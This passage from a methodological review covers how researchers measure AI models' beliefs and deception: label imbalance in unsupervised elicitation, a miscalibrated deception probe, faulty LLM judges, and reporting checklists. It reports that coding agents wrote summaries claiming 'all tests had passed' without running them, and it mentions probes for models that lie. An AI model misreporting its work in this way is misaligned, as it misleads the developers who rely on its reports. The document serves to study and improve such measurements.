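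When labels are doubtful, one option is unsupervised elicitation, which tries to get true answers out of a model without using any human labels. One such method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), appends "Yes" and "No" to the same question and looks for a direction in the activations along which the two versions get confident, opposite readings. A simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), takes the direction along which the difference between the two versions varies most.

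Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, point out that earlier tests mostly used balanced training sets. Without labels, researchers can't know whether a set is balanced, and many real sets won't be. Most computer commands, for instance, are harmless.

A simplified calculation shows why imbalance can hurt. Both methods begin by subtracting the average activation of the "Yes" versions from each of them, and likewise for the "No" versions, in order to remove the effect of the word itself. Suppose that the truth signal in the "Yes" versions is +a when "Yes" is correct and −a when it is wrong, and that "Yes" is correct for a share p of the questions. The average is then (2p − 1)a. Subtracting it leaves 2(1 − p)a for the correct versions and −2pa for the wrong ones, so

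variance of the truth signal = 4p(1 − p)a².

This variance is a² in a balanced set. It falls to about 0.04a² when "Yes" is correct for 99% of the questions, and to zero at 100%. Any feature that varies more, such as the length or topic of the question, can then take the place of truth.

Canavan and colleagues tested the effect of label imbalance on two tasks. The first was to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones, after training on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. The second used solutions to school maths problems, and the share of correct solutions in the training set ranged from 0% to 100%. They used Llama 3.1 8B for both tasks, and also the 70B version for the commands. No method they tried worked reliably when the labels were imbalanced. Combining several predictors, or adding labelled examples from easier tasks, helped only partly.

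Their scoring was also generous to the methods that don't use labels. A direction found without labels doesn't show which end means "true", so they chose the end that gave the better ranking. This keeps every score at or above chance, but a researcher without labels couldn't make that choice.

They found related problems when another feature stood out more than truth. On comments rated by a fact-checking website, most methods picked up political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. They also tested the methods on a mix of maths solutions and political opinions. The opinions should have received middling scores because they have no objective answer, but again no method was reliable. These opinions are a more natural example of the third class than invented cities.

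### A few lies and many honest answers

Tyagi and Heimersheim seem at first to reach the opposite conclusion about imbalance. They tested whether a probe can learn to detect a rare behaviour from only 1 to 10 positive examples, and compared a balanced training set with one that added many negatives. The larger set had 1,750 ordinary emails in the spam task and 340 honest answers in the dishonesty task.

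On average, the unbalanced sets were better. For the five best types of probe, they raised the AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. The advantage almost disappeared with 50 to 150 positive examples. It was also small for text messages, a kind of spam outside the training data. There the AUROC rose by 0.012, but the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate fell by about 3 percentage points.

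The two studies don't really conflict, because Tyagi and Heimersheim knew the labels. With five spam emails, their balanced set contains only ten emails, so they are mainly comparing more data with less. For two types of probe, they also gave each class equal total weight. With 5 spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones, each spam email then counts 350 times as much as an ordinary one. This correction isn't possible with CCS and PCA, because they have no labels to identify the rare examples.

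A researcher with a few verified lies should therefore keep all the honest answers and reweight them. Adding artificial lies may help a little. In the spam task, doubling the positive examples with emails written by a language model raised the AUROC by 0.026, but increasing them 10- or 20-fold made the probes worse. A researcher with no labels has a harder problem, because collecting more data doesn't reveal whether the set is balanced.

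Tyagi and Heimersheim tested their probes on equal numbers of positives and negatives, so their results don't show what share of alarms would be correct in actual use. If a model lies in one answer out of 1,000, and a probe catches 60% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, only about 6% of the probe's alarms will be correct.

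## Cases in which researchers traced a result to their own instrument

Most of the experiments above set out to find measurement errors. In the cases below, researchers were studying something else and found that a fault in their own instrument had created a result, exaggerated it or made it unusable. None of these studies measured a model's belief in a particular claim, though the closest involved a probe for deception, and deception depends on belief. The others measured how models reason in Greek, what teams of AI agents assert and how coding agents describe their own work, but they used scoring programs and judges like those in belief studies.

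### A scorer that took the last option mentioned

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, list six ways their instruments produced misleading results while they trained models to reason in Greek. The largest error came from the program that scored multiple-choice answers. The prompt required the letter of the answer on a separate line, but the program ignored this line and recorded whichever option the response mentioned last.

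Kirouane and Petrocheilos traced a trained model's false lead of 29.8 percentage points on one test to their own scoring program, which penalised models that explained why the other options were wrong. If a model answered A, 350°F, and then explained that B, 450°F, would burn the cake, the program would record B. The lead disappeared when they made the program read the requested answer line first. In a belief study, the same fault could count a model as believing the 450°F claim because it had explained why the claim is wrong.

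The repaired program still searches the whole response if the requested line is missing, as it was in 24% of the trained Qwen model's answers. On maths questions, that model scored 83.3%, while the original model scored 92.9%. Among answers that included the line, the scores were 95.8% and 96.0%. Most of the apparent loss therefore came from answers in the wrong format, although the trained model may also have left out the line more often when it couldn't solve the problem.

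### Other faults in the Greek study

Changing the answer format reversed another result. All 12 trained versions had scored about 3 points lower than the original model on common-sense questions, which looked like forgetting. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked 300 of the same questions again and allowed only a letter as the answer, training seemed to have raised the score by 1.7 points. That is only about five questions, so it is weak evidence of an improvement, but it suggests that the loss depended on the format. The letter-only format was no better in general, since on logic questions it lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

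A default setting almost caused a larger error. While testing a further round of training, the researchers measured the starting model again and found that only 1.1% of its answers lacked the requested line, compared with 24% before. They ran the current scorer on the old answers and got 24.1%, which ruled out a change in the scorer as the cause. The new answers differed because the program that generated them had switched off the model's written reasoning by default, although the file names still indicated that it was on.

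The further training did reduce the share of answers without the line, to 2.5%. But if the researchers had tested the trained model with reasoning off and compared the result with the old 24%, they would have seen a similar improvement even if the training had had no effect.

The same project used a judge to assess the grammar of Greek texts. The judge passed 23 of 58 texts from one trained model, compared with 32 of 57 from the original. The program that separated reasoning from answers had left a stray formatting marker at the start of the trained model's texts, and the judge treated it as bad Greek. After the researchers removed the marker, the judge passed 40 of the 58, a higher rate than the original model's. No human checked the judge's verdicts, so the corrected figures are still uncertain.

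Some faults have smaller effects. The maths scorer read 17.500, the Greek way of writing seventeen and a half thousand, as 17.5, so it rejected five correct answers. This lowered one score by 0.45 points.

The researchers had allowed for label imbalance, so it was not one of the six faults. Their logic questions came from a pool with 891, 270 and 165 items in its three classes. A model that always gave the most common answer would have an accuracy of 67% on this pool, but its average accuracy across the three classes would be only 33%, so the researchers reported that average.

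Even so, the logic scores were unstable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained one configuration, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the training data. The share of true statements that the model identified as true fell from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the retrained model answered "unknown" instead. A researcher who had trained each version only once could easily have attributed this drop to the training data.

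### A judge that counted reported errors as false claims

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdraws a finding from the June 2026 version of the same study. In that version, Rodrigues reported that teams of AI agents made more false statements when every agent could read its teammates' messages. The rate rose from 49.2% to 65.8%, and Rodrigues concluded that one agent's errors were spreading to the others.

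The June runs had saved only the judge's summaries, so Rodrigues could not rescore them. A later, unpublished revision saved the full outputs. In its main task, a planner, a booking agent and an advisor prepared a trip, but the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. A judge received six facts about the trip and flagged each one that an agent's message contradicted. By this count, sharing messages raised the error rate from 28.9% to 55.4%.

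Rodrigues then read 50 messages from a planner or advisor that had seen the booking agent's error. Most reported the error as the booking agent's claim. A planner might write that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task says Barcelona. The judge had counted such reports as false statements about the destination.

To measure the effect, Rodrigues had three new judges label each fact in 1,832 messages. They distinguished wrong values that an agent stated as its own from those it attributed to another source. The results for the main comparison, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, were:

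| What counts as an error | Messages not shared | Messages shared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any contradiction (original judge) | 28.9% | 55.4% | +26.5 points |
| Any wrong value (new judges) | 27.3% | 47.3% | +20.0 points |
| Wrong value attributed to another source | 14.8% | 36.9% | +22.0 points |
| Wrong value stated as the agent's own | 12.5% | 10.4% | −2.1 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the last difference is −4.6 to +0.4 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Among the 50 messages, the new judges found none in which the planner or advisor stated the wrong destination as its own.

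The judge's error biased the comparison because its size depended on the condition. In general,

difference in wrong values mentioned = difference in own claims + difference in reports.

The last term was not zero because agents reported their teammates' errors more often when they shared messages. Agents can only report errors they have seen, and sharing messages let them see more, so running more trials would not have removed this bias.

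The bias was close to its maximum. The planner and advisor sent five of every eight judged messages, and the wrong destination affected two of the six facts, the city and the airport. If all of their messages had mentioned both wrong values, the rate would have risen by 5/8 × 2/6, or 20.8 percentage points. Their reports actually raised it by 20.4 points.

The prompts told agents to point out discrepancies, which may have encouraged these reports. When Rodrigues removed those instructions in later trials, sharing messages still increased the number of wrong values mentioned.

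It is less certain whether sharing messages has a small effect on what agents assert. In 40 new trials per condition, the rate of wrong assertions fell by 5.1 points when an assertion counted as wrong only if both Claude judges found the error, but rose by 1.6 points when one judge was enough. With Llama agents, teammates adopted the wrong destination in 2 of 40 messages. These effects are all far smaller than 26.5 points. But human labels for 120 of the messages are still pending, so for now the correction depends on the judgement of other language models.

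Rodrigues also had two Claude models each relabel 648 of the 1,832 messages six times, with small changes to the prompt or to the messages' format or length. This introduced a new instrument error, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 often wrote out its reasoning before its labels and a length limit cut off 977 of its 3,888 replies. A rule fixed in advance counted missing labels as no error. With one version of the prompt, this affected 296 of the 648 messages, and sharing messages then seemed to reduce mentions of wrong values by 15 points. Rodrigues attributes this result mostly to the cut-off replies.

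Rodrigues's case is a real example of the problem described earlier with the 450°F claim, in which a judge mistakes a mention for agreement.

### A threshold set on tokens instead of answers

Outside researchers found the previously mentioned calibration error in a deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described in 2025. The probe averages its scores over the tokens of an answer. It was supposed to detect at least 96% of deceptive answers at a threshold that only 1% of ordinary answers exceed.

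Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the probe's 96% detection rate for deceptive answers on a role-playing test only by copying a step in the released code that differed from the published description. The code pooled the tokens from all the ordinary answers and set the threshold so that 1% of tokens exceeded it. It should have averaged the token scores within each answer and set the threshold so that 1% of those answers exceeded it. With the correct threshold, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

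An invented example shows how the two calculations can differ. Suppose 980 of 1,000 ordinary answers have 200 tokens each and low scores, while the other 20 are single words with high scores. The 20 words are about 0.01% of all tokens, so they hardly affect a threshold set on tokens. But they are 2% of the answers, and all of them may exceed that threshold. The false alarm rate would then be at least 2% instead of 1%. In the real data, the two calculations may have differed for another reason.

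The claim that the probe could detect 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms was wrong. The correction did not change the probe's ability to rank deceptive answers above honest ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that the choice of threshold was unstable, and that small changes, such as using a different layer of the model, could greatly alter the detection rate.

Cooney and colleagues also looked for the source of the doubtful labels in the earlier test of lying under pressure. That test counts a model as lying if it answers a multiple-choice question correctly in harmless contexts but incorrectly in a harmful one. An automated check found that the answer key was wrong for 20% of the questions, that 8% had several correct or ambiguous answers and that 2% had no correct answer. Spot checks by hand suggested a similar error rate. If the key is wrong, an answer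 labelled as a lie may be correct and honest. In another dataset built in the same way, however, the check flagged only one label as wrong, and Cooney and colleagues disagreed with that judgement.

### A judge that failed its check against hand coding

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found a faulty instrument before they drew conclusions from it. They studied 5,851 sessions in which AI agents wrote code for real developers, and compared each agent's final summary with the log of what it had done. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to list the steps agents said they planned to take, and to judge whether the log supported claims in the summary that simple matching rules couldn't settle.

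The researchers compared both stages with hand coding. For plans, they checked 50 passages from which the model had extracted 171 steps. The agent had not stated 33 of those steps, so 81% were right. The model had missed nothing in 41 of the passages. The combined score was 0.814, above the minimum of 0.75 they had set in advance.

The judge of claims did much worse. Its labels matched the person's on only 56% of a sample of 99 claims, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.185. Most of the errors favoured the agent. The judge marked 66 claims as supported, but the person agreed on only 29 of those. In one unsupported claim, an agent wrote that all tests had passed, although the log showed that it had searched the test files and never run them.

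According to the automatic labels, 35.3% of all claims were unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat this figure as a lower bound because the judge was lenient. They report it only as a description, draw no conclusions from it, and base their analysis on their other measures.

One of these was the share of an agent's actions that its summary left out, which averaged 90.6%. The judge still helped to match claims to actions, but the researchers argue that a lenient judge would match too many and make this figure too low. A larger problem is that each claim can match only one action, so a claim to have updated twelve files would count as one action. The typical session had 59 actions and four claims. Even if every claim matched a different action, 55 of the 59 (93%) would count as left out. The high figure therefore reflects the matching rule and the length of the summaries as well as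 which actions the agents reported.

Another measure asked whether summaries resembled the plan more than the actions when the two differed:

index = share of the summary that fits the plan − share that fits the log.

Each share counts only types of action that appear in the same order in both texts. The index rose as agents departed further from their plans, and the researchers concluded that summaries drift back towards the abandoned plan. But part of this rise follows from how the index is defined. It can be positive only when an agent departs from its plan, because if the agent carried out every planned step in order, any part of the summary that fits the plan also fits the log. Hand coding would not reveal this, because the problem would remain even if every label were correct.

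### How common such errors are

These cases show that the faults occur in real research, but not how common they are, because errors that nobody finds go unreported. Errors that produce the expected result may be especially hard to notice. Kirouane and Petrocheilos write that their false findings all matched their expectations, and that they believed the findings until they ran a further check.

Researchers may also keep their doubts private. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) contains 13 statements in which psychologists explain why they lost confidence in one of their own published findings. An accompanying survey suggested that such doubts were surprisingly common, but that few researchers had made theirs public. Some feared for their reputation or career, and others thought nobody would care.

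Broader checks of published papers find many errors. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) reports arithmetic or statistical problems in 22 of 49 papers, though the sample was not representative. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues used GPT-5 to check 2,500 AI papers and found an average of 4.66 possible mistakes in each. Human reviewers examined 316 of these possible mistakes and confirmed 83.2%, most of them minor. The checker also found 60% of the mistakes the researchers deliberately inserted into other papers. If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the true average would be about 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60, or 6.5 mistakes per paper.

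Both studies looked for errors visible in the papers themselves, such as wrong formulas and inconsistent tables, so neither figure estimates how often an instrument produces a false result. Researchers had to inspect the code, read the models' answers or compare the automatic labels with human ones to find the faults described here.

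## What a report of a belief measurement should contain

Readers can't detect many of the errors described so far unless researchers publish the relevant figures, and reviews of published papers suggest that many researchers don't. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models. A keyword search and then GPT-4o mini narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 522, and 29 experts read those and excluded 77.

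One expert answered a fixed set of questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark measured, its tasks, its scoring and its claims. A second expert independently coded a random 46 of the papers. Their average agreement was 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which corrects for chance by treating every possible answer as equally likely. On a yes/no question, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time, so the review's percentages are approximate:

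- 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, though the experts considered almost half of those definitions contested.
- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured it.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Only 17.1% of these benchmarks used a language model as a judge. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) looks at automatic grading more directly, in 67 papers about uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 61 used an automated method to grade answers as correct or incorrect, and only 14 of those 61 (23%) checked the method against human judgement. Neither review covered studies of belief, so we don't know how those studies compare.

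Most of the eight recommendations from Bean and colleagues apply directly to belief studies. Researchers should define what they measure, keep other abilities such as following a format from affecting the score, choose representative questions, report uncertainty, analyse errors, justify the test's validity and explain the limits of any dataset they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, which usually means that a model saw the test during training. In a study of implanted beliefs, the danger is that test claims closely resemble claims in the training documents, so Sutradhar and Roger excluded test claims that were too similar to any training claim.

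### A checklist for studies that use a judge

Fiedler gives a more specific list for studies in which a language model grades the answers:

1. State what the reported rate estimates, and whether it is the judge's raw figure or a corrected one.
2. Treat the rate for one model and the difference between two models as separate problems.
3. Describe the human-labelled calibration set, including its size and whether the models share it.
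4. Give confidence intervals, and state which sources of chance they cover.
5. Give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J, with intervals.
6. When comparing models, also give the difference in J, with an interval.
7. If these figures look bad, make a weaker claim.

All seven apply to a study that judges free-text answers before and after training. A study of a single model can skip the sixth. If a program instead of a judge reads one-word answers, the third, fifth and sixth do not apply, but the program must be checked separately.

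Fiedler's results on law questions show why the second item matters. By one judge's raw labels, Gemma was more accurate than Qwen by 2.5 percentage points, almost exactly the true gap of 2.6. But the judge had greatly overestimated the accuracy of both models, and the two errors happened to cancel out when one score was subtracted from the other. Readers who saw only the difference would have thought the judge was accurate.

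The checklist covers the steps after the models have answered. A belief study also has to report how it asked the questions, how it balanced their labels, whether a model that only pretended to hold a belief would pass, and how many answers are missing.

### An example report

Suppose researchers have trained a model on documents claiming that ordinary cakes bake best at 450°F. The study and its figures are invented. Its report would begin with these details:

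- Claim: ordinary cakes bake best at 450°F. The frozen butter and extra vanilla are not part of it.
- What counts as belief: an answer expresses the belief if it gives or uses 450°F, or 232°C, as the right temperature. Mentioning 450°F in order to reject it doesn't count. Answers without a temperature, including refusals, stay in the total as a separate group.
- Models: the original model, the trained model, and the original model with an instruction to pretend that the claim is true. The third is a control for tests that can't tell belief from pretence.
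- Yes/no questions: 200 about 450°F and the same 200 about 350°F. A program reads the answers, and none were unreadable.
- Free text: 1,000 requests for recipes and baking advice, with one answer to each from the original model and one from the trained model. The pretending model answers 100 of them.
- Judge: ExampleJudge 2.1 at temperature 0. Its prompt asks, "Does this answer treat 450°F as the right temperature for an ordinary cake? A mention that rejects it is a no." It includes four example answers, two labelled "yes" and two labelled "no", because unbalanced examples can shift a judge's verdicts. The judge returned a readable label for every answer.
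- Human labels: two people label another 200 randomly chosen answers from each of the first two models, and all 100 from the pretending model. They settle disagreements without seeing the judge's verdicts.

Neither the people nor the judge knows which model wrote an answer. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) recommends hiding this from the judge and keeping at least one measure that needs no judge, such as the yes/no questions here. If a study combines several judge decisions into one label, people should check that final label. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) explains that most of the separate decisions can be right while the way they are combined is wrong.

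The results fit in one table. The 95% margins of error cover random variation in the choice of questions and human-labelled answers, but not how much the results would change if the researchers retrained the model.

| | Original model | Trained model | Pretending model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to 450°F | 10% | 70% | 96% |
| "Yes" to 350°F | 90% | 70% | 4% |
| Belief rate, yes/no questions | 10% ± 3 | 50% ± 4 | 96% ± 2 |
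| Belief rate, free text, raw | 4.5% ± 1.3 | 37.5% ± 3.0 | not judged |
| Belief rate, free text, corrected | 2% ± 2 | 30% ± 5 | 58% ± 10 (human labels only) |
| Human labels: 450°F / 350°F / no temperature | 4 / 116 / 80 | 60 / 60 / 80 | 58 / 2 / 40 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 3 of 4 | 54 of 60 | |
| Judge's specificity | 190 of 196 | 119 of 140 | |

The original model strongly favoured 350°F over 450°F. The trained model favours neither. It answers "yes" equally often to both temperatures and uses each in the same number of its human-labelled recipes. The training therefore removed the true belief but did not clearly replace it with the false one. The pretending model scored higher than the trained model in both modes. These tests can't show whether the trained model's 450°F answers come from belief or from pretence, and the researchers should say so.

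The belief rates of 50% on the yes/no questions and 30% on the free-text questions differ because 40% of the trained model's free-text answers contained no temperature. Half of the answers that did contain one gave 450°F, which matches the yes/no rate.

A report should give sensitivity and specificity for each model as well as J, because models with similar values of J can have different error rates. J is 0.72 for the original model and 0.75 for the trained one, but specificity is 97% for one and 85% for the other. The difference of 0.03 in J also has a margin of error of about 0.44, because the original model produced only four real positives. The similar values of J are therefore not a good reason to use one set of error rates for both models.

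### The same study with something left out

Each row of the next table removes one item from the report and keeps the rest.

| Left out | Result |
|---|---|
| The questions about 350°F | Belief seems to rise from 10% to 70%, so the model appears to favour 450°F. |
| All human labels | The free-text rate is 37.5% ± 3.0, which excludes the better estimate of 30%. |
| The trained model's human labels | Corrected with the original model's error rates, the free-text rate is 48%. |
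| Answers without a temperature | The free-text rate is 50% instead of 30%. |
| The pretending model | Nothing in the report warns readers that a model can pass both tests by pretending. |

The 48% is also very unstable. It would have been 36% if the judge had recognised all four of the original model's positives instead of three. Readers need the trained model's human labels to tell that both figures are too high.

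### Which practices to adopt first

The next table ranks the practices roughly by value for money, using estimated costs. The evidence is mostly about how large each error can be, and only some of the practices have been shown to remove the error.

| Practice | Extra cost | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the scoring rules and read a sample of answers scored as failures | A few hours | Strong: large false effects disappeared after repairs |
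| Count refusals, unclear answers and unreadable labels | Almost none | Strong: losses differ greatly between models and modes |
| Ask forward and reverse questions | Up to twice as many short questions | Strong: response bias is common and varies in direction |
| Add a pretending model | One prompt and another test run | Good, but from two studies |
| Balance the judge's example labels | Almost none | Limited: one judge and a few sets of examples |
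| Add a second elicitation mode | Another test | Strong for weaker models, less so for the best ones |
| Label answers from each model by hand | Hundreds of labels | Strong: theory, simulations and real comparisons |
| Try several wordings of the judge's prompt | Several more judging runs | Moderate: wording matters, but few studies measure how much |
| Train the model several times | Several times the training cost | Limited: one striking case |

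A report should begin with a check of the answers scored as wrong, because this takes little effort and can overturn a whole result. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a test in which a model seemed to get 154 of 400 questions right without a hint and none of 400 right with a misleading one. Every answer scored as wrong contained the correct answer, followed by a source marker that the prompt had asked for. After the researchers removed the marker, all 800 answers were scored as correct.

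A report should also include its scoring rules, because small details in them can change the results. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026), a single character in an unreported text-matching rule changed a score by 29.5 percentage points. On another test, the official scorer replaced an answer it had already read as correct with a different option on 153 of 600 questions. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) recommends publishing the checks for such errors next to every score.

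A report should also say how many answers are missing, since counting them takes little work. Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which all 16 of a model's answers were readable. In the werewolf game, that was every case for GPT-5.6 Terra but only 63% for Llama 3.1 70B. Because they published these percentages, readers can see that the Llama result covers a selected part of the test. Judges also sometimes fail to return a valid verdict. In *SciIntBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 returned one on 99.5% of 21,600 answers and Claude Opus 4.7 on 95.5%. Missing results may not be random. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports 30 unreadable results out of 210, including every answer to two of the questions.

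The best evidence for a second mode comes from a study of preferences. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or losing their memory between conversations. Hung used five ways of asking, including a forced choice and an exchange rate between outcomes, and repeated each five times. The main analysis covers five models because the other three gave too few usable answers.

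Hung then split up the differences between the models' preferences. One part, V₁, is the same whichever way the models are asked, and the other, V₂, changes with the way of asking. The share that depends on the way of asking is

V₂ / (V₁ + V₂) = 87.6%.

In simulated data where the way of asking had no effect, the share was below 36.5% in 95% of cases. In the real data, it stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung left out any one model or any one way of asking. Hung estimates that a reliable profile of one model's preferences would require about 38 ways of asking.

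Smolin and Wilder found much closer agreement between modes, but they asked strong models about uncertain facts. A model may have steadier beliefs about a patient's health than about its own shutdown. Two or three modes are probably enough for a belief study of a leading model, but Hung's result is a reason to check that they agree before relying on any one.

Hung could use 92.3% of the answers when the models read descriptions of intensity in words, but 71.9% when they had to state an exchange rate. Comparing ways of asking may therefore also mean comparing different sets of answers.

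A report should include the whole prompt in its original order, because small details can affect the results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines a test of how easily models give in to users who disagree with them. Moving the instruction about the answer format changed how often they gave in, even though the wording stayed the same. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* proposes rewording the judge's instructions while keeping the answers fixed, but warns that three versions are too few for a precise estimate.

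Researchers with almost no budget can still adopt the first five practices. If they have no human labels, they should call the judge's figure a raw rate and avoid drawing conclusions from small differences.

### Balanced tests and real use

In real use, hardly anyone asks about baking a cake at 450°F, so a belief rate balanced between questions about 450°F and 350°F is a poor estimate of how often users would get an answer based on the false claim. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement by the US standards agency about statistical models for AI evaluation, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks may confuse different notions of performance.

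Publishing the result for each class largely solves this problem, because readers can apply their own weights. Suppose that 95% of users' yes/no questions about cakes mention 350°F and 5% mention 450°F. The trained model sides with 450°F in 30% of its answers to the first kind of question and 70% of its answers to the second, so the expected rate is

0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 32%.

The balanced rate is 50%. This and the 32% are both correct, but they measure different things. Readers could not work out the two class rates from the 32% alone. The calculation assumes that the model answers users as it answers the test questions, which only a sample of real conversations could confirm.

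### Wider intervals after correction

Correcting for a judge's errors usually widens the interval. In the example, the trained model's raw rate has a margin of 3 points and its corrected rate a margin of 5. But the raw interval, 34.5% to 40.5%, excludes the best estimate of 30%. That bias is too large to accept for the added precision, even for a researcher who would tolerate a slight one.

The choice of correction also matters. Dividing by J, as Lee and colleagues recommend, would give the trained model's rate a margin of about 7.5 points. The 200 human labels alone would give 6.4 points, so this correction would be less precise than ignoring the judge altogether. The table therefore uses PPI++:

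corrected rate = h + λ(r − rₕ).

Here h is the rate among the human-labelled answers, r is the judge's rate on the 1,000 other answers, and rₕ is the judge's rate on the human-labelled ones. The weight on the judge's labels, λ, is about 0.56 here. If the human-labelled sample happened to contain unusually many 450°F recipes, rₕ would tend to be higher than r, and the formula would lower the estimate. In the example, r and rₕ are both 37.5%, so the estimate stays at 30%, but the margin shrinks to about 5 points.

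PPI++ can still fail with a very poor judge, as it did in Fiedler's biology test. If the best available interval is too wide to support the conclusion, the researchers need more human labels or a weaker conclusion.

### Averages that hide disagreement

Averaging scores over modes can hide differences between them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses a "False Fact Alignment" score, the mean of three measures of belief, for five implanted claims. A mean of 0.6 could come from three scores of 0.6, or from two scores of 0.9 and one of zero.

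An average is less misleading when the report also gives the separate results behind it. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models' tendency to give in to users, reports one effect separately for questions a model mostly gets right and questions it mostly gets wrong. In one condition, the effects were 27.5 and 41.7 percentage points, respectively. Their equally weighted average was 34.6, with an interval from 10.6 to 56.0. The table also gives the size of each group and marks any group with fewer than five cells of data. Both groups were marked in this condition, so readers can see how little data the average is based on.

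Sutradhar and Roger report every result by type of claim because an overall belief rate would depend on how many egregious claims the test contained, and most of those were hard to implant.

Averaging over modes makes the most sense when a set of claims ranks in nearly the same order in each mode. The cake study has only one claim, so the researchers can't check this and should report the 50% and the 30% separately.
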